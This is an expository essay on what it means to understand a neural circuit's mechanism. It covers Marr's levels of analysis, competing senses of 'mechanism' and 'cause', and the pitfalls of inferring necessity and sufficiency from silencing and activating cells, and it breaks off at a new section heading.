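# What counts as having understood a neural circuit's mechanism

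## Circuits, mechanisms and the question of when to stop

A neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that carry out a function, such as detecting motion or driving feeding. Neuroscientists have studied some circuits for more than half a century and still disagree about which of them anyone has understood. They disagree only partly because evidence is missing. Two researchers can accept every published result on a circuit and still differ on whether the question is answered, because one wanted to know what the circuit computes and the other wanted to know which cells drive the behaviour, or how those cells connect. An endpoint is the state of knowledge at which someone declares a question about a circuit answered, and neuroscientists use several.

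### Neurons, circuits and the ways of studying them

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically and combines inputs from other cells. Most neurons fire a brief pulse (a spike) when the voltage across their membrane passes a threshold, and the spike travels along a fibre to other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition).

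The word "circuit" comes from electronics, but a neural circuit has no casing to show where it ends, so researchers draw the boundary around the neurons that seem to matter for the function they are studying. Parker (2025), in *Neuronal Circuits*, accordingly describes circuits by their influence on sensation, movement or cognition.

Researchers record from a neuron by measuring its activity, either with an electrode that picks up the voltage or with a fluorescent protein that brightens when the cell is active. A recording shows what a cell does while an animal sees or does something, but not whether the animal needed that cell. To find out, researchers silence neurons by cooling, drugging or killing them, and watch for a change in behaviour. They also activate neurons, once mainly with electric current and now often with optogenetics. In optogenetics, they insert a gene for a light-sensitive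 protein into chosen cells, so that a flash of light makes those cells fire without activating their neighbours. Other light-sensitive proteins silence the cell instead. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a standard case: researchers stimulate neurons in a rodent's central amygdala, part of a region deep in the brain with a large role in fear, and the animal freezes.

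A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers usually make one by cutting the tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing each slice with an electron microscope and tracing every fibre from one image to the next.

### Explaining and understanding

People who ask how a circuit works want an explanation and usually hope for understanding. Philosophers distinguish the two, and Thompson reviews their work for neuroscientists in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021). An explanation is a description that answers a why-question, and its quality depends mainly on how it relates to the facts. Understanding is a state that a person or a research field reaches. The feeling of having understood is poor evidence of either, since a scientist can have it about a false theory. A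 scientist can even master a false theory and use it fluently.

Thompson adds that an explanation is always of a phenomenon, never of an object. "Explaining the brain" can only be shorthand for explaining all the things the brain does, and the same holds for a circuit. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues note in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that one circuit may generate several behaviours, so a research group could finish explaining one of them and have hardly started on another. The question "Do we understand this circuit?" is therefore incomplete until someone says which of the circuit's activities they mean.

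Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must be simple enough for a person to grasp. For *What does it mean to understand the brain?*, Cashin-Garbutt (2022) put the title question to nine neuroscientists. One of them, Zahid Padamsey, imagined a supercomputer that simulates every atom in the brain. The simulation would reproduce the brain's activity, he said, but nobody would understand anything, because the model would have far too many parameters. Thompson discusses a similar view, on which a person understands a neural network only when what they know about it could be compressed into something like a textbook. She replies that what scientists find intelligible changes as they develop new concepts and tools, so a theory's opacity today is weak evidence against it. The disagreement affects when to stop studying a circuit, since on Padamsey's view someone could predict its activity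 perfectly and still not understand it.

*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) takes a more practical test from the philosophy of causation. Someone understands a system if they can say what it would have done had its working parts been different. A person who reads a car's speed off the speedometer can predict the speed very well but won't know what would happen if the fuel line narrowed.

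### What neuroscientists mean by "mechanism"

Neuroscientists mostly write in their papers and grant applications that they are looking for a mechanism. The core of the philosophical idea is fairly stable. According to the entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a mechanism consists of parts, the things those parts do, and the arrangement in space and time through which they together produce the behaviour of the whole. Arrangement matters because a clock's gears do not tell the time when they are heaped on a table. The entry also distinguishes two things people may want when they ask for a mechanism. One is a history, such as how a child comes to be able to remember episodes. The other is an account of inner workings, such as how an adult brain stores an episode, and this is what people want when they ask how a circuit works.

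Laboratory usage is much looser. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, a review by a philosopher of science and a bioengineer, sort it into three uses:

- A narrow use, for small physical parts that act on one another, described in detail and with verbs such as "bind", "block" and "bend". The ion channels that let charge into a neuron are a typical case.
- A broad use, for nearly any system of causes. If activity in one brain area brings about a behaviour, that counts as a mechanism whether or not anyone knows how the area does it.
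- A non-causal use, for things that merely accompany or make up a phenomenon, such as the "neural correlates" of consciousness, or for mathematical properties of a network's shape.

When light stimulates a rodent's amygdala and the animal freezes, the experimenters have found a mechanism of freezing in the broad sense. They haven't yet found one in the narrow sense because they cannot say which physical events lead from the stimulated cells to the motionless animal. Van Bree would not call the result a mechanism either, but for a different reason. He requires both the physical parts and the algorithm they carry out, meaning the rules by which the parts turn inputs into outputs. He calls such results "premechanistic" because they narrow down where and when a mechanism operates but don't describe how it works. By his standard, a complete inventory of neurons and synapses also falls short, and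 so does a computer model with no tie to actual cells.

These differences affect careers, because a missing mechanism is a common reason for rejecting papers and grant applications. Many journals ask for "mechanistic insight", but Ross and Bassett found in published peer reviews that authors and referees disagree about what would supply it. Some want to see how a process unfolds step by step, others want evidence from manipulation, and others want factors that are necessary and sufficient for the outcome. One referee can therefore reject work for lacking a mechanism when another would have accepted it.

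The word "cause" has the same problem. Barack, Miller and colleagues, in *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience* (2022), describe an animal that has learned to fear a sound. Many neuroscientists would agree that processing in the amygdala causes the fearful behaviour and that processing in the ear does not. They mean what the philosopher Ned Hall calls causal production, which covers the events most integral to bringing the behaviour about. But the behaviour also depends on the ear, and an experimenter who randomly disturbed activity in both places would find that both affected the behaviour. Whether the ear counts as a cause therefore depends on whether "cause" means production or dependence.

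As a modest remedy, Barack and colleagues propose that authors define "causal" when they use it, preferably adding a modifier, as in "causal production". Ross and Bassett ask the same for "mechanism". *What are mechanisms?*, a shorter version for working neuroscientists published in The Transmitter in October 2024, extends the request to journal editors and funding agencies. It also borrows the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's name for such terms, "suitcase" words, so called because their users have to unpack them. In philosophy, Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* traces part of the quarrel to a different source, the mixing of questions about mechanisms themselves, representations of mechanisms, and explanations that cite mechanisms.

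In their review, Ross and Bassett recommend the narrow use, though they do not think small-scale detail always explains best. They argue that the non-causal use suggests causal knowledge where there is none, and that the broad use adds nothing to the word "cause". They reject keeping all three meanings because they think the meanings contradict one another. They want "circuit", "pathway" and "network" to be respected as causal terms in their own right, so that nobody has to call a finding a mechanism to publish it.

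This would make the vocabulary more consistent, but a field that agreed on the narrow definition would still have to decide how much detail is enough. Ross and Bassett themselves note that scientists who use the word narrowly tend to say a mechanism is only ever partly known, since there is always more detail to uncover. Van Bree's definition comes closer to setting a stopping point, though a demanding one.

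### One vending machine, several answers

Deciding when a mechanism has been understood is difficult even for simple machines. Suppose a vending machine sells crisps for 1.50 and accepts only 50-cent coins, and somebody asks how it works.

If someone asks how a vending machine works, "It releases a packet once you have paid 1.50" is a correct answer. So is a list of steps: the machine stores a number that starts at 0, adds 50 for each coin, and releases a packet when the number reaches 150. Another model might count down from 150 to 0, and customers couldn't tell the difference. A tinkerer might find that the machine stops selling when he unplugs the coin sensor, and that a packet drops when he connects a battery to the motor. He can then answer by naming some parts that a sale depends on. The manufacturer can answer with the complete wiring diagram. The owner may never have looked inside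 the machine, but can use years of sales records to forecast how often the motor will turn on a hot Friday.

Someone with access to the machine's memory could also find out whether it counts up or down. She puts in one coin and then raises the stored number by 50. If the machine counts up, the number goes from 50 to 100, and one more coin buys the crisps. If it counts down, the number goes from 100 to 150, and she needs three more coins. The same intervention has different results under the two possible algorithms, so she can tell which one the machine runs.

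Every one of these people has said something true about how the machine works, and most of them could not give the others' answers. The owner's forecasts, for instance, would be exactly as good if the machine counted the other way. (Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a serious version of the exercise when they tried neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor, whose design engineers already knew.)

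### Six endpoints

The neuroscientists Cashin-Garbutt asked disagreed about what it means to understand the brain. Sarah Ruediger said that the field can already record from and disturb many brain areas but lacks an algorithm for what a structure computes and how that computation shapes behaviour. Joe Paton's test was whether we can build a brain. Michele Basso wanted to be able to take something apart and get it working again. Ben Hayden cared about relieving conditions such as addiction and depression, and said that if researchers manage that, it hardly matters whether they understand the brain.

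Hayden's criterion concerns what knowledge is good for. Among criteria for having the knowledge in the first place, six cover most of the ground:

- *Function known*: someone can say what the circuit computes and why that suits the animal's task.
- *Algorithm known*: someone can say by which steps, and on which internal quantities, the circuit gets from input to output.
- *Causal role shown*: silencing the cells impairs the behaviour, or activating them evokes it.
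- *Parts and wiring known*: someone has identified the circuit's cells, their properties and the connections between them.
- *Activity predicted*: a model forecasts the circuit's activity, or the behaviour, in cases outside the data that its builders fitted it to.
- *Algorithm verified in the parts*: someone has matched the steps of an algorithm to particular cells and synapses, and interventions on those have the effects that the algorithm implies.

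Some of these endpoints have a long history. The vision scientist David Marr treated function, algorithm and physical implementation as separate levels of analysis, and the physiologist Allen Selverston drew up a checklist for parts and wiring in 1980. The list is not a ranking, and research need not reach the endpoints in the order given.

How long it took to work out a circuit depends on the endpoint chosen. John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986. In 2017, Krakauer and colleagues listed the worm's genome, cell types and connectome as known, but still called the understanding of how all this produces its behaviour "frustratingly incomplete". The work was therefore finished in 1986 if the endpoint is knowing the parts and wiring, but still unfinished in 2017 if it is knowing the algorithm behind the worm's behaviour.

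Without a fixed endpoint, the question also tends to grow. Anne Churchland, another of Cashin-Garbutt's nine, contrasted biology with a moon landing, where the job is done on arrival. Once neuroscientists know which areas take part in a decision and what those areas compute, she said, they will ask how the neurons came to be that way and how the animal learned. These are good questions, but adding them to the original one means it never gets answered, and leaves no way to compare one circuit's history with another's. People who want to use a finding also have to decide how much understanding is enough. A clinician looking for a drug target may be able to act on a causal role alone. An engineer who hopes to borrow from the circuit for an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores each situation or action, would have to decide which of the six to wait for.

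## Marr's three levels of analysis

Two of the six endpoints, function known and algorithm known, go back to David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s. Marr began as a theorist of neurons. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. According to the theory, each of the cerebellum's 15 million Purkinje cells, its large output neurons, could learn more than 200 patterns. Marr (1982) recalls in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, that the theory came to disappoint him because, even if it was correct, no one could learn from it how to program a mechanical arm.

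Marr had the same complaint about recordings from single neurons. If somebody found a "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, we would know that such a cell exists, but not why the brain has one or how to build one out of other cells.

### From four levels to three

Marr worked out an alternative with Tomaso Poggio, who had just proposed levels of his own in a study of fly vision with Werner Reichardt. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), Marr and Poggio wrote that researchers need to understand the nervous system at four "nearly independent" levels. Marr (1976) explained them further in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, a working paper he wrote alone that August:

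- the computation itself, which depends on the problem to be solved;
- the algorithm that carries it out;
- the mechanisms that the algorithm uses, such as adders, multipliers and memories;
- the hardware, such as transistors, neurons and synapses.

Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into pure frequencies. Mathematicians can define it without saying how to calculate it. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use an algorithm that works step by step, while one with a laser and photographic plates would use an optical algorithm that works in parallel. The computation is the same in both cases, but the choice of algorithm depends on the available mechanisms.

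*Vision* (1982) describes the three levels that neuroscientists now cite. It drops the separate level that an earlier version of the scheme gave to adders and memories. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that suits the task. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses. The implementation level covers the physical parts, which in a brain are cells, synapses and ion channels.

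### The cash register

Marr illustrates the levels with a supermarket cash register. What it computes is addition, which takes a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to a single number, 7. This is true whatever numerals the machine uses. Why it adds, and doesn't multiply, depends on what people expect of a bill. Marr lists four expectations:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with an item costs the same as the item.
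2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Dividing the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference either.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing.

Multiplication already fails the first, since an item costing 3 together with nothing would cost 3 × 0 = 0.

Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition. Strictly, they define a commutative group, of which addition is only one example. A register that starts again at 0 after 99 also satisfies all four conditions, though it would total items costing 60 and 70 as 30. For prices in whole cents, this register can be excluded by adding the condition that replacing an item with a more expensive one must always raise the bill. A one-cent item then has to raise every total by exactly one cent, and any price is a sum of one-cent items. Marr's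 slip is harmless here, but it shows that a computational theory can seem complete and still allow more than one computation.

The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure is to add each column from right to left and carry. To add 37 and 25, the register adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, for a total of 62. This procedure wouldn't work with Roman numerals, which have no columns to carry between. The same representation can also allow more than one procedure. A register using Arabic numerals could instead start at 37 and count up 25 times, which is slower but gives the same total.

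The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, such as the cogs in an old cash register or the transistors in a newer one. A child adding from right to left may use the same algorithm as the register, with neurons in place of transistors. Marr also gives the example of a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, which plays noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

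### The argument for starting at the top

Marr thought neuroscientists had neglected the computational level and that it mattered most. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many different algorithms can carry out one computation.
2. Many different devices can run one algorithm.
3. So studying the parts alone will not reveal the task, and research should start from the task.

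Sound localisation in real brains supports the first premise well. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm that uses this difference. Fibres delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts before they reach neurons that fire only when both signals arrive together. Which neuron fires indicates where the sound came from. Krakauer and colleagues report that experiments largely confirmed this scheme in barn owls, but that mammals such as gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit.

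The number of algorithms depends on how finely one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines artificial networks trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic that the faulty register does. The networks look different at the circuit level, but the paper identifies a single abstract algorithm that they share. Anyone who claims that two animals use different algorithms should therefore say at what level of detail the algorithms differ.

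Marr (1982) supports the second premise in *Vision* with the example of the retina. He held that one class of retinal cells signals ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image, G blurs it slightly, ∇² measures how far the brightness at a point differs from that of its surroundings, and ∗ means applying the filter at every point. Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories built a silicon chip that computes the same thing at television rates.

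Some algorithms suit a given device much better than others. Marr points out that a brain has around ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates. Brains can therefore use algorithms that do many things in parallel. Knowing the parts makes some algorithms unlikely, even if it doesn't identify the one in use.

So both premises hold, with qualifications, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They imply that someone who knows the task cannot work out the parts. The conclusion is about working out the task from the parts, which looks more feasible. For example, a patient engineer with a complete wiring diagram of a vending machine could work out what it will do with any sequence of coins.

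She could not learn from the diagram why the machine should do that. Some cells in a frog's retina respond to small, dark, moving spots, and the frog snaps at such spots. Physiologists called the cells "bug detectors", but whether a spot is a bug depends on what lives in the frog's pond, not on anything inside the cells. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend the computational level because it relates a mechanism to the environment that determines which computations the mechanism needs to perform. With this premise added, the argument works for the "why" half of the computational level.

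For the "what" half, Marr claims that people will understand an algorithm "more readily" by studying the problem than by studying the hardware, which he compares to studying bird flight by looking only at feathers. Pillow (2024) thinks the history of research counts against this claim. Marr's computation-first approach led him to algorithms that became dead ends in computer vision. Meanwhile, researchers who simply recorded from brains made discoveries that no analysis of the task had anticipated, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about, and replay, in which the hippocampus repeats during rest the activity patterns of an earlier journey.

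I think Pillow's examples show that starting at the computational level is not reliably faster. They don't show that recordings can replace that level, because we can find a grid cell without knowing what it is for. *What Is Computational Neuroscience* (1988) had already criticised both extremes. It argued that complete detail about single neurons would not explain properties that belong only to networks, and that a purely top-down strategy dismisses the brain's structure as irrelevant.

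### Behaviour before circuits

Krakauer and colleagues revived Marr's ordering in 2017, when optogenetics and connectomes had made the parts of neural circuits far easier to study. They begin with careful experiments on behaviour, rather than with a theory of the task as Marr did, and want researchers to break behaviour down into component processes before looking for the neurons responsible.

Krakauer and colleagues mainly criticise the habit of treating an intervention as an explanation. Experimenters silence a circuit, see the behaviour change, and conclude that the circuit "mediates", "underlies" or "is involved in" the behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues call these filler terms because they only repeat the causal result. Their test is whether the finding would help someone instruct a robot to do the same thing, and often it would not.

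Their example of what goes wrong is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers inferred that these cells let the monkey understand the other's intention. But the experiments used behaviour only to make the neurons fire, and did not test separately whether the monkey understood anything.

Weakly electric fish are a better example of the value of their approach. These fish generate an electric field and sense objects by the way they distort it. For years physiologists applied distortions across the whole fish. Then researchers tracked fish hunting in three dimensions and calculated the signals that reached their brains. Prey turned out to distort the field over only a small patch of the body, while the fish treat whole-body distortions as communication. When experimenters distorted the field over small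 patches instead, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes the two kinds of signal differently. The behavioural work thus changed what physiologists found. For the barn owl, however, Krakauer and colleagues say only that it is hard to imagine physiologists working out the circuit without Jeffress's idea.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, the paper's message probably seemed obviously true to most psychologists, but neuroscientists immediately began debating it.

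Grid cells are a counterexample to any strict rule that behavioural analysis comes first. The owl and the gerbil can be used against Krakauer and colleagues as well as for them, because both animals face the same well-specified problem, and nobody could have learned from the problem alone that their algorithms differ. Krakauer and colleagues' four chosen cases also can't show how often research that starts from circuits succeeds. But they say only that behavioural work comes first "for the most part", and they expect findings about neurons to feed back into theories of the algorithm. This qualified claim is reasonable advice, though it would take many counterexamples to refute it.

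### Objections to the levels themselves

The phrase "nearly independent" has attracted the most criticism, including from Marr himself. In the last chapter of *Vision*, an imaginary objector asks him whether the levels are really independent, and he answers, "Not really". He says that the task alone determines the computational theory, but the algorithm depends on both the theory and the hardware.

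The objector then imagines two theories of one process. The first is much better, but neurons can easily implement only the second, cruder one. Marr agrees that this has probably happened in the perception of shape from shading, where the physicist's equations may be too hard for neurons to solve and people rely on simplistic assumptions instead. He replies that studying the ideal solution still helps researchers find the simpler one. That may be true, but he has conceded that a correct analysis of a problem can misdescribe what the brain computes.

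Thirty years later, in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio wanted to re-emphasise the connections between the levels. His paper with Reichardt had called for studying nervous systems at all levels simultaneously, and he says this idea nearly disappeared when he and Marr rewrote the argument. He asks that a theory of vision make predictions about computations, algorithms and biophysics together. He also adds two levels above the computational one, learning and evolution, because, he argues, an engineer who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can build a machine that recognises them without understanding which algorithm it ends up using.

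Poggio's paper ends with objections from two colleagues. Keith Nishihara suggests that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it belongs beside vision rather than above it. Joel Leibo asks whether evolution is anything more than a particular learning algorithm. Nishihara's arrangement seems better because it separates a circuit's history from its inner workings. Poggio's demand for tests at several levels still holds without treating learning and evolution as extra levels.

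*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several proposals for moving the boundaries between levels. Allen Newell and John Anderson separated algorithms from the cognitive architecture that runs them. Neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Resource-rational analysis blurs the line between computation and algorithm, because it asks which mental steps would be best for a rational agent to use. These proposals make it difficult to defend exactly three levels, but the endpoints require only that a claim about function can survive when a claim about the algorithm fails. Marr's own work provides an example. He and Poggio published an algorithm for stereo vision in 1976, then concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does not use it. They replaced it in 1979 and kept the computational theory.

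Another worry is that a computational account can be fitted to almost any behaviour after the fact. If we assign a penalty of 0 to whatever the animal did and 1 to everything else, its behaviour counts as optimal. The problem can also be less obvious. Krakauer and colleagues cite work that explains the slow movements of Parkinson's patients by a skewed trade-off between effort and accuracy, but a sceptic can reply that some trade-off will fit any speed. The idea inspired experiments in mice, in which suppressing certain cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, made movements less vigorous. This shows that the cells matter for vigour, but it is compatible with other explanations of why patients are slow. A harder test would be to estimate the trade-off from one task and use it to predict speeds in another.

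Marr's theory of stereo vision shows how to avoid the problem. To judge depth, the brain has to match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. Marr narrows down the possible matches with two assumptions. The first is that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each point gets at most one depth. The second is that matter holds together, so depth changes smoothly almost everywhere. Anyone can check these assumptions against the physical world without observing people's behaviour. Not every behaviour will have such an account, though. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* notes that some advocates of neural network models doubt that many aspects of human behaviour have a functional explanation at all.

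Marr's levels are three questions about one system, and a researcher can ask all three about a system of any size. For example, filtering the image is one step in the algorithm of vision, but it is also the retina's own task, with its own algorithm and implementation. People often misread the levels as levels of size, with behaviour at the top, circuits in the middle and molecules at the bottom. The levels that Poggio and Reichardt proposed did look like this until Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The objection is therefore correct about the mismatch, but it counts against this common misreading of Marr.

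### What "function known" requires

Someone who claims to know a circuit's function has to state exactly which outputs go with which inputs, and show that this mapping suits a task the animal faces. Marr's formula for the retina meets the first requirement. He called it a precise specification "from a computational point of view", but added that a retinal physiologist would not accept it as a description of what the retina does, because a physiologist wants to know how the retina computes it.

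Some philosophers would put this endpoint, "function known", at the start of research. *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* argues that the job of the computational level is to delineate the phenomenon for which scientists then seek a mechanism. On that reading, a group that knows the function has only identified what it needs to explain. This seems to understate the achievement in cases like stereo vision, where working out what the brain must compute, and why it is possible at all, took years.

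A claim about function can turn out to be false in several ways:

- The circuit gives other outputs than the claim implies. Researchers used to call some retinal cells blob detectors, but the cells also respond to lines, edges and pairs of blobs.
- The task is not the one the animal faces. An experimenter who took an electric fish's response to whole-body distortions for prey detection would have had the wrong task.
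- The assumptions about the world are false, or they allow other computations too, as Marr's four conditions for the bill do.

### What "algorithm known" requires

Someone who claims to know a circuit's algorithm needs to describe its steps and representations and provide evidence against other algorithms that compute the same function. Correct outputs don't provide that evidence, because the other algorithms would produce the same outputs.

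Mistakes and delays are more informative. Marr observes that different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles, and the time they took rose linearly with the angle between the objects. This suggests that people rotate a mental image step by step, although Marr calls the interpretation controversial.

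Behaviour may still not distinguish between the candidate algorithms. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern neural networks now show many of the behaviours that psychologists had taken as evidence that people think by manipulating symbols. This removes much of the evidence for the symbolic algorithm without refuting it. The paper adds that a symbolic account may still be useful at the computational level.

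Recordings from inside the system give only limited evidence of how it computes. Being able to read a quantity off the activity of some neurons doesn't show that the rest of the circuit uses it. Similar patterns of activity in two systems also don't show that they compute in the same way, a caution that *Representation biases* (2025) repeats from earlier work. *Representation biases* reports that many neuroscientists therefore call activity a representation only if they can decode it reliably and it has causal effects.

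A claim to know the algorithm is false if the circuit makes errors or shows delays that the algorithm could not produce, or if it never represents a quantity that the algorithm needs. If a rival algorithm explains the same evidence, the claim may be true, but nobody knows yet. To tell the two algorithms apart, an experimenter may have to change an intermediate quantity directly, as the woman with access to the vending machine's memory did.

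## Necessity and sufficiency: silencing and activating cells

The woman who raised the vending machine's stored number knew which single quantity she was changing. Experiments on brains are usually cruder. Researchers silence or activate whole sets of cells, then describe the cells as necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Many papers report both results, and some neuroscientists consider the mechanism understood at this endpoint, "causal role shown".

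### Two meanings of the same words

In logic, when the statement "if P, then Q" is true, P is sufficient for Q and Q is necessary for P. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay uses bachelors as an example in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*. Every bachelor is unmarried, so being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried, and being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor. This relationship has no exceptions and is not causal.

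In the experimental sense, cells are necessary for a behaviour if silencing or removing them abolishes or impairs it. They are sufficient if activating them evokes the behaviour under the conditions tested.

To see how far apart the two senses are, suppose that an animal moves whenever it is awake and at least one of two groups of cells, A and B, is active. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

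| Group A | Group B | Animal | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | silent | awake | yes |
| silent | silent | awake | no |
| silent | active | awake | yes |
| active | silent | anaesthetised | no |

An experimenter who tests awake animals while B happens to be silent sees only the first two rows. The animal moves when A is active and stops when A is silent, so A is necessary and sufficient in the experimental sense. But A is not logically necessary, because the animal can move with A silent if B is active, and it is not logically sufficient, because an anaesthetised animal stays still even when A is active.

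The logical and experimental senses of "sufficient" also have different implications. In logic, if P is sufficient for Q, then Q is necessary for P. But nobody who shows that A's activity is sufficient for movement means that movement is necessary for A's activity.

### The command neuron

Neuroscientists took this standard largely from research on invertebrates. In 1964 Wiersma and Ikeda described cells in the crayfish that "command" its swimmerets, the small paddling limbs under the abdomen. Many researchers came to call any cell a command neuron if stimulating it evoked some behaviour. Kupfermann and Weiss objected in *The command neuron concept* (1978) that this usage ignored what the cell does in the animal's normal life.

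In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recall that they were provoked by a giant neuron they had been studying in the sea slug *Aplysia*. It was reported to have very extensive connections and looked like an ideal command neuron, but stimulating it never evoked behaviour and only altered activity already under way. Meanwhile, other researchers found that the corresponding cells in related molluscs could evoke behaviour, and some called those cells command neurons.

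Kupfermann and Weiss proposed that a command neuron should be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour. Their test has three parts:

1. Record the cell while the animal receives a stimulus and performs a well-specified behaviour.
2. Remove the cell and show that the stimulus no longer evokes the behaviour.
3. Make the cell fire in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour follows.

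The last part is demanding. A flash of light that makes a thousand cells fire together may evoke a behaviour even though those cells may never fire that way on their own.

A group of cells can also pass the test as a whole, and Kupfermann and Weiss call such a group a command system. Some of its members may evoke part of the behaviour alone, while others evoke nothing alone but alter what the rest produce. Kupfermann and Weiss also warned that labelling a cell a command neuron could make it harder to discover the complex causes of behaviour.

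The journal printed commentaries with the paper, several with sceptical titles, including Hoyle's *Who believes in "command neurons?"* and Chapple's *Do we need "command" neurons?* According to the subtitle of *Command neurons* (1978), a more precise definition exposes gaps in the evidence and limits to the models. Kupfermann and Weiss remember the debate as mostly about whether such a narrow definition was useful. When the journal returned to the subject in 1986, Janis Weeks called the concept good in theory but hard to justify in practice.

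Most later experiments manipulate populations of cells, which creates a problem the single-cell definition did not have. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, point out that different cells in a population may be responsible for the silencing and activation results. Suppose a genetic marker labels 100 cells, of which 20 can start an attack and another 20 keep the animal alert enough to fight. Activating all 100 evokes attacks and silencing all 100 abolishes them, although no single cell both starts attacks and keeps the animal alert. Anderson and Sternberg suggest writing that such cells are necessary and sufficient "as a population".

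They find the same ambiguity in one of the smallest known cases, a pair of neurons that controls feeding in the fruit fly. One could argue that activating either neuron is enough to start feeding, but stopping it requires silencing both. In that case, neither neuron would be necessary by itself.

### What can go wrong in a small circuit

Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, uses circuits of a few cells to show that an experimenter could draw the wrong conclusion even if she silenced or activated exactly the cells she chose, with no side effects on their neighbours.

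In the simplest circuit, only the cell x1 drives the output cell y. Activating x1 makes y fire and silencing x1 stops it, so both tests correctly show that x1 drives y. If the circuit also has a backup cell, x2, that takes over when x1 falls silent, silencing x1 no longer changes y. x1 then looks unnecessary, even though it was driving y until the experiment began. This is a case of degeneracy, in which different parts can produce the same function.

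Electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes the eyes jump, and each area has its own connection to the brainstem cells that control eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, animals that permanently lose one area have only temporary deficits, while animals that lose both have lasting ones. An experimenter who removed only the frontal eye field and tested the animal after it had recovered could wrongly conclude that the area plays no part in eye movements.

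*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives a similar warning about the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that memory retrieval does not require this area, yet activity there can be sufficient for retrieval. When an experiment shows that an area is unnecessary, the result applies only to the conditions tested.

A relay cell leads to a different error. In a version of Parker's circuit with illustrative numbers, y fires only when it receives four units of input, and x1, x2, x3 and x4 supply one unit each. x1 also excites the other three. Activating x1 therefore activates the other three and makes y fire, while silencing x1 removes their drive and stops y. By the experimental definition, x1 is necessary and sufficient, but it supplies only a quarter of the input y needs. Activating x1 while silencing x2, x3 and x4 would reveal this, because y would stay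 silent.

Parker makes the same point about a chain in which x1 excites x2, x2 excites x3, and so on. x1 may not even be necessary, because another input could start the chain at x2.

Feedback makes the results harder still to read. In one of Parker's computer simulations, x1 excites an output cell y1 and an inhibitory cell x2, and x2 inhibits y1. If the signals run only forwards, making x2 more active lowers y1's activity and removing x2 raises it, as anyone would expect. But suppose y1 also sends excitation back to x1. Removing x2 still raises y1's activity, but making x2 more active now sets off a cycle:

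1. x2 inhibits y1 more strongly, so y1's activity falls.
2. y1 sends less excitation back to x1.
3. x1 excites x2 less, which releases y1 from some of the inhibition.
4. y1's activity rises, which excites x1 and through it x2, so that y1's activity falls again.

The activity of y1 therefore oscillates. Although x2 just inhibits y1, someone who saw only this result might think x2's function is to generate a rhythm.

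Other connections in the circuit can completely hide a cell's effect. Suppose x2 inhibits a second output cell, y2, as well as y1, and y2 in turn inhibits y1. Removing x2 then raises y1's activity directly, but also lowers it by freeing y2 to inhibit y1 more. When the two changes cancel, x2 appears to have no influence on y1.

These circuits show that such errors are possible, but they don't show how often the errors happen in real brains. An experimenter who knew all the connections could avoid most of these errors, but researchers often silence cells because they don't yet know how the circuit works.

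### Brief silencing and permanent damage

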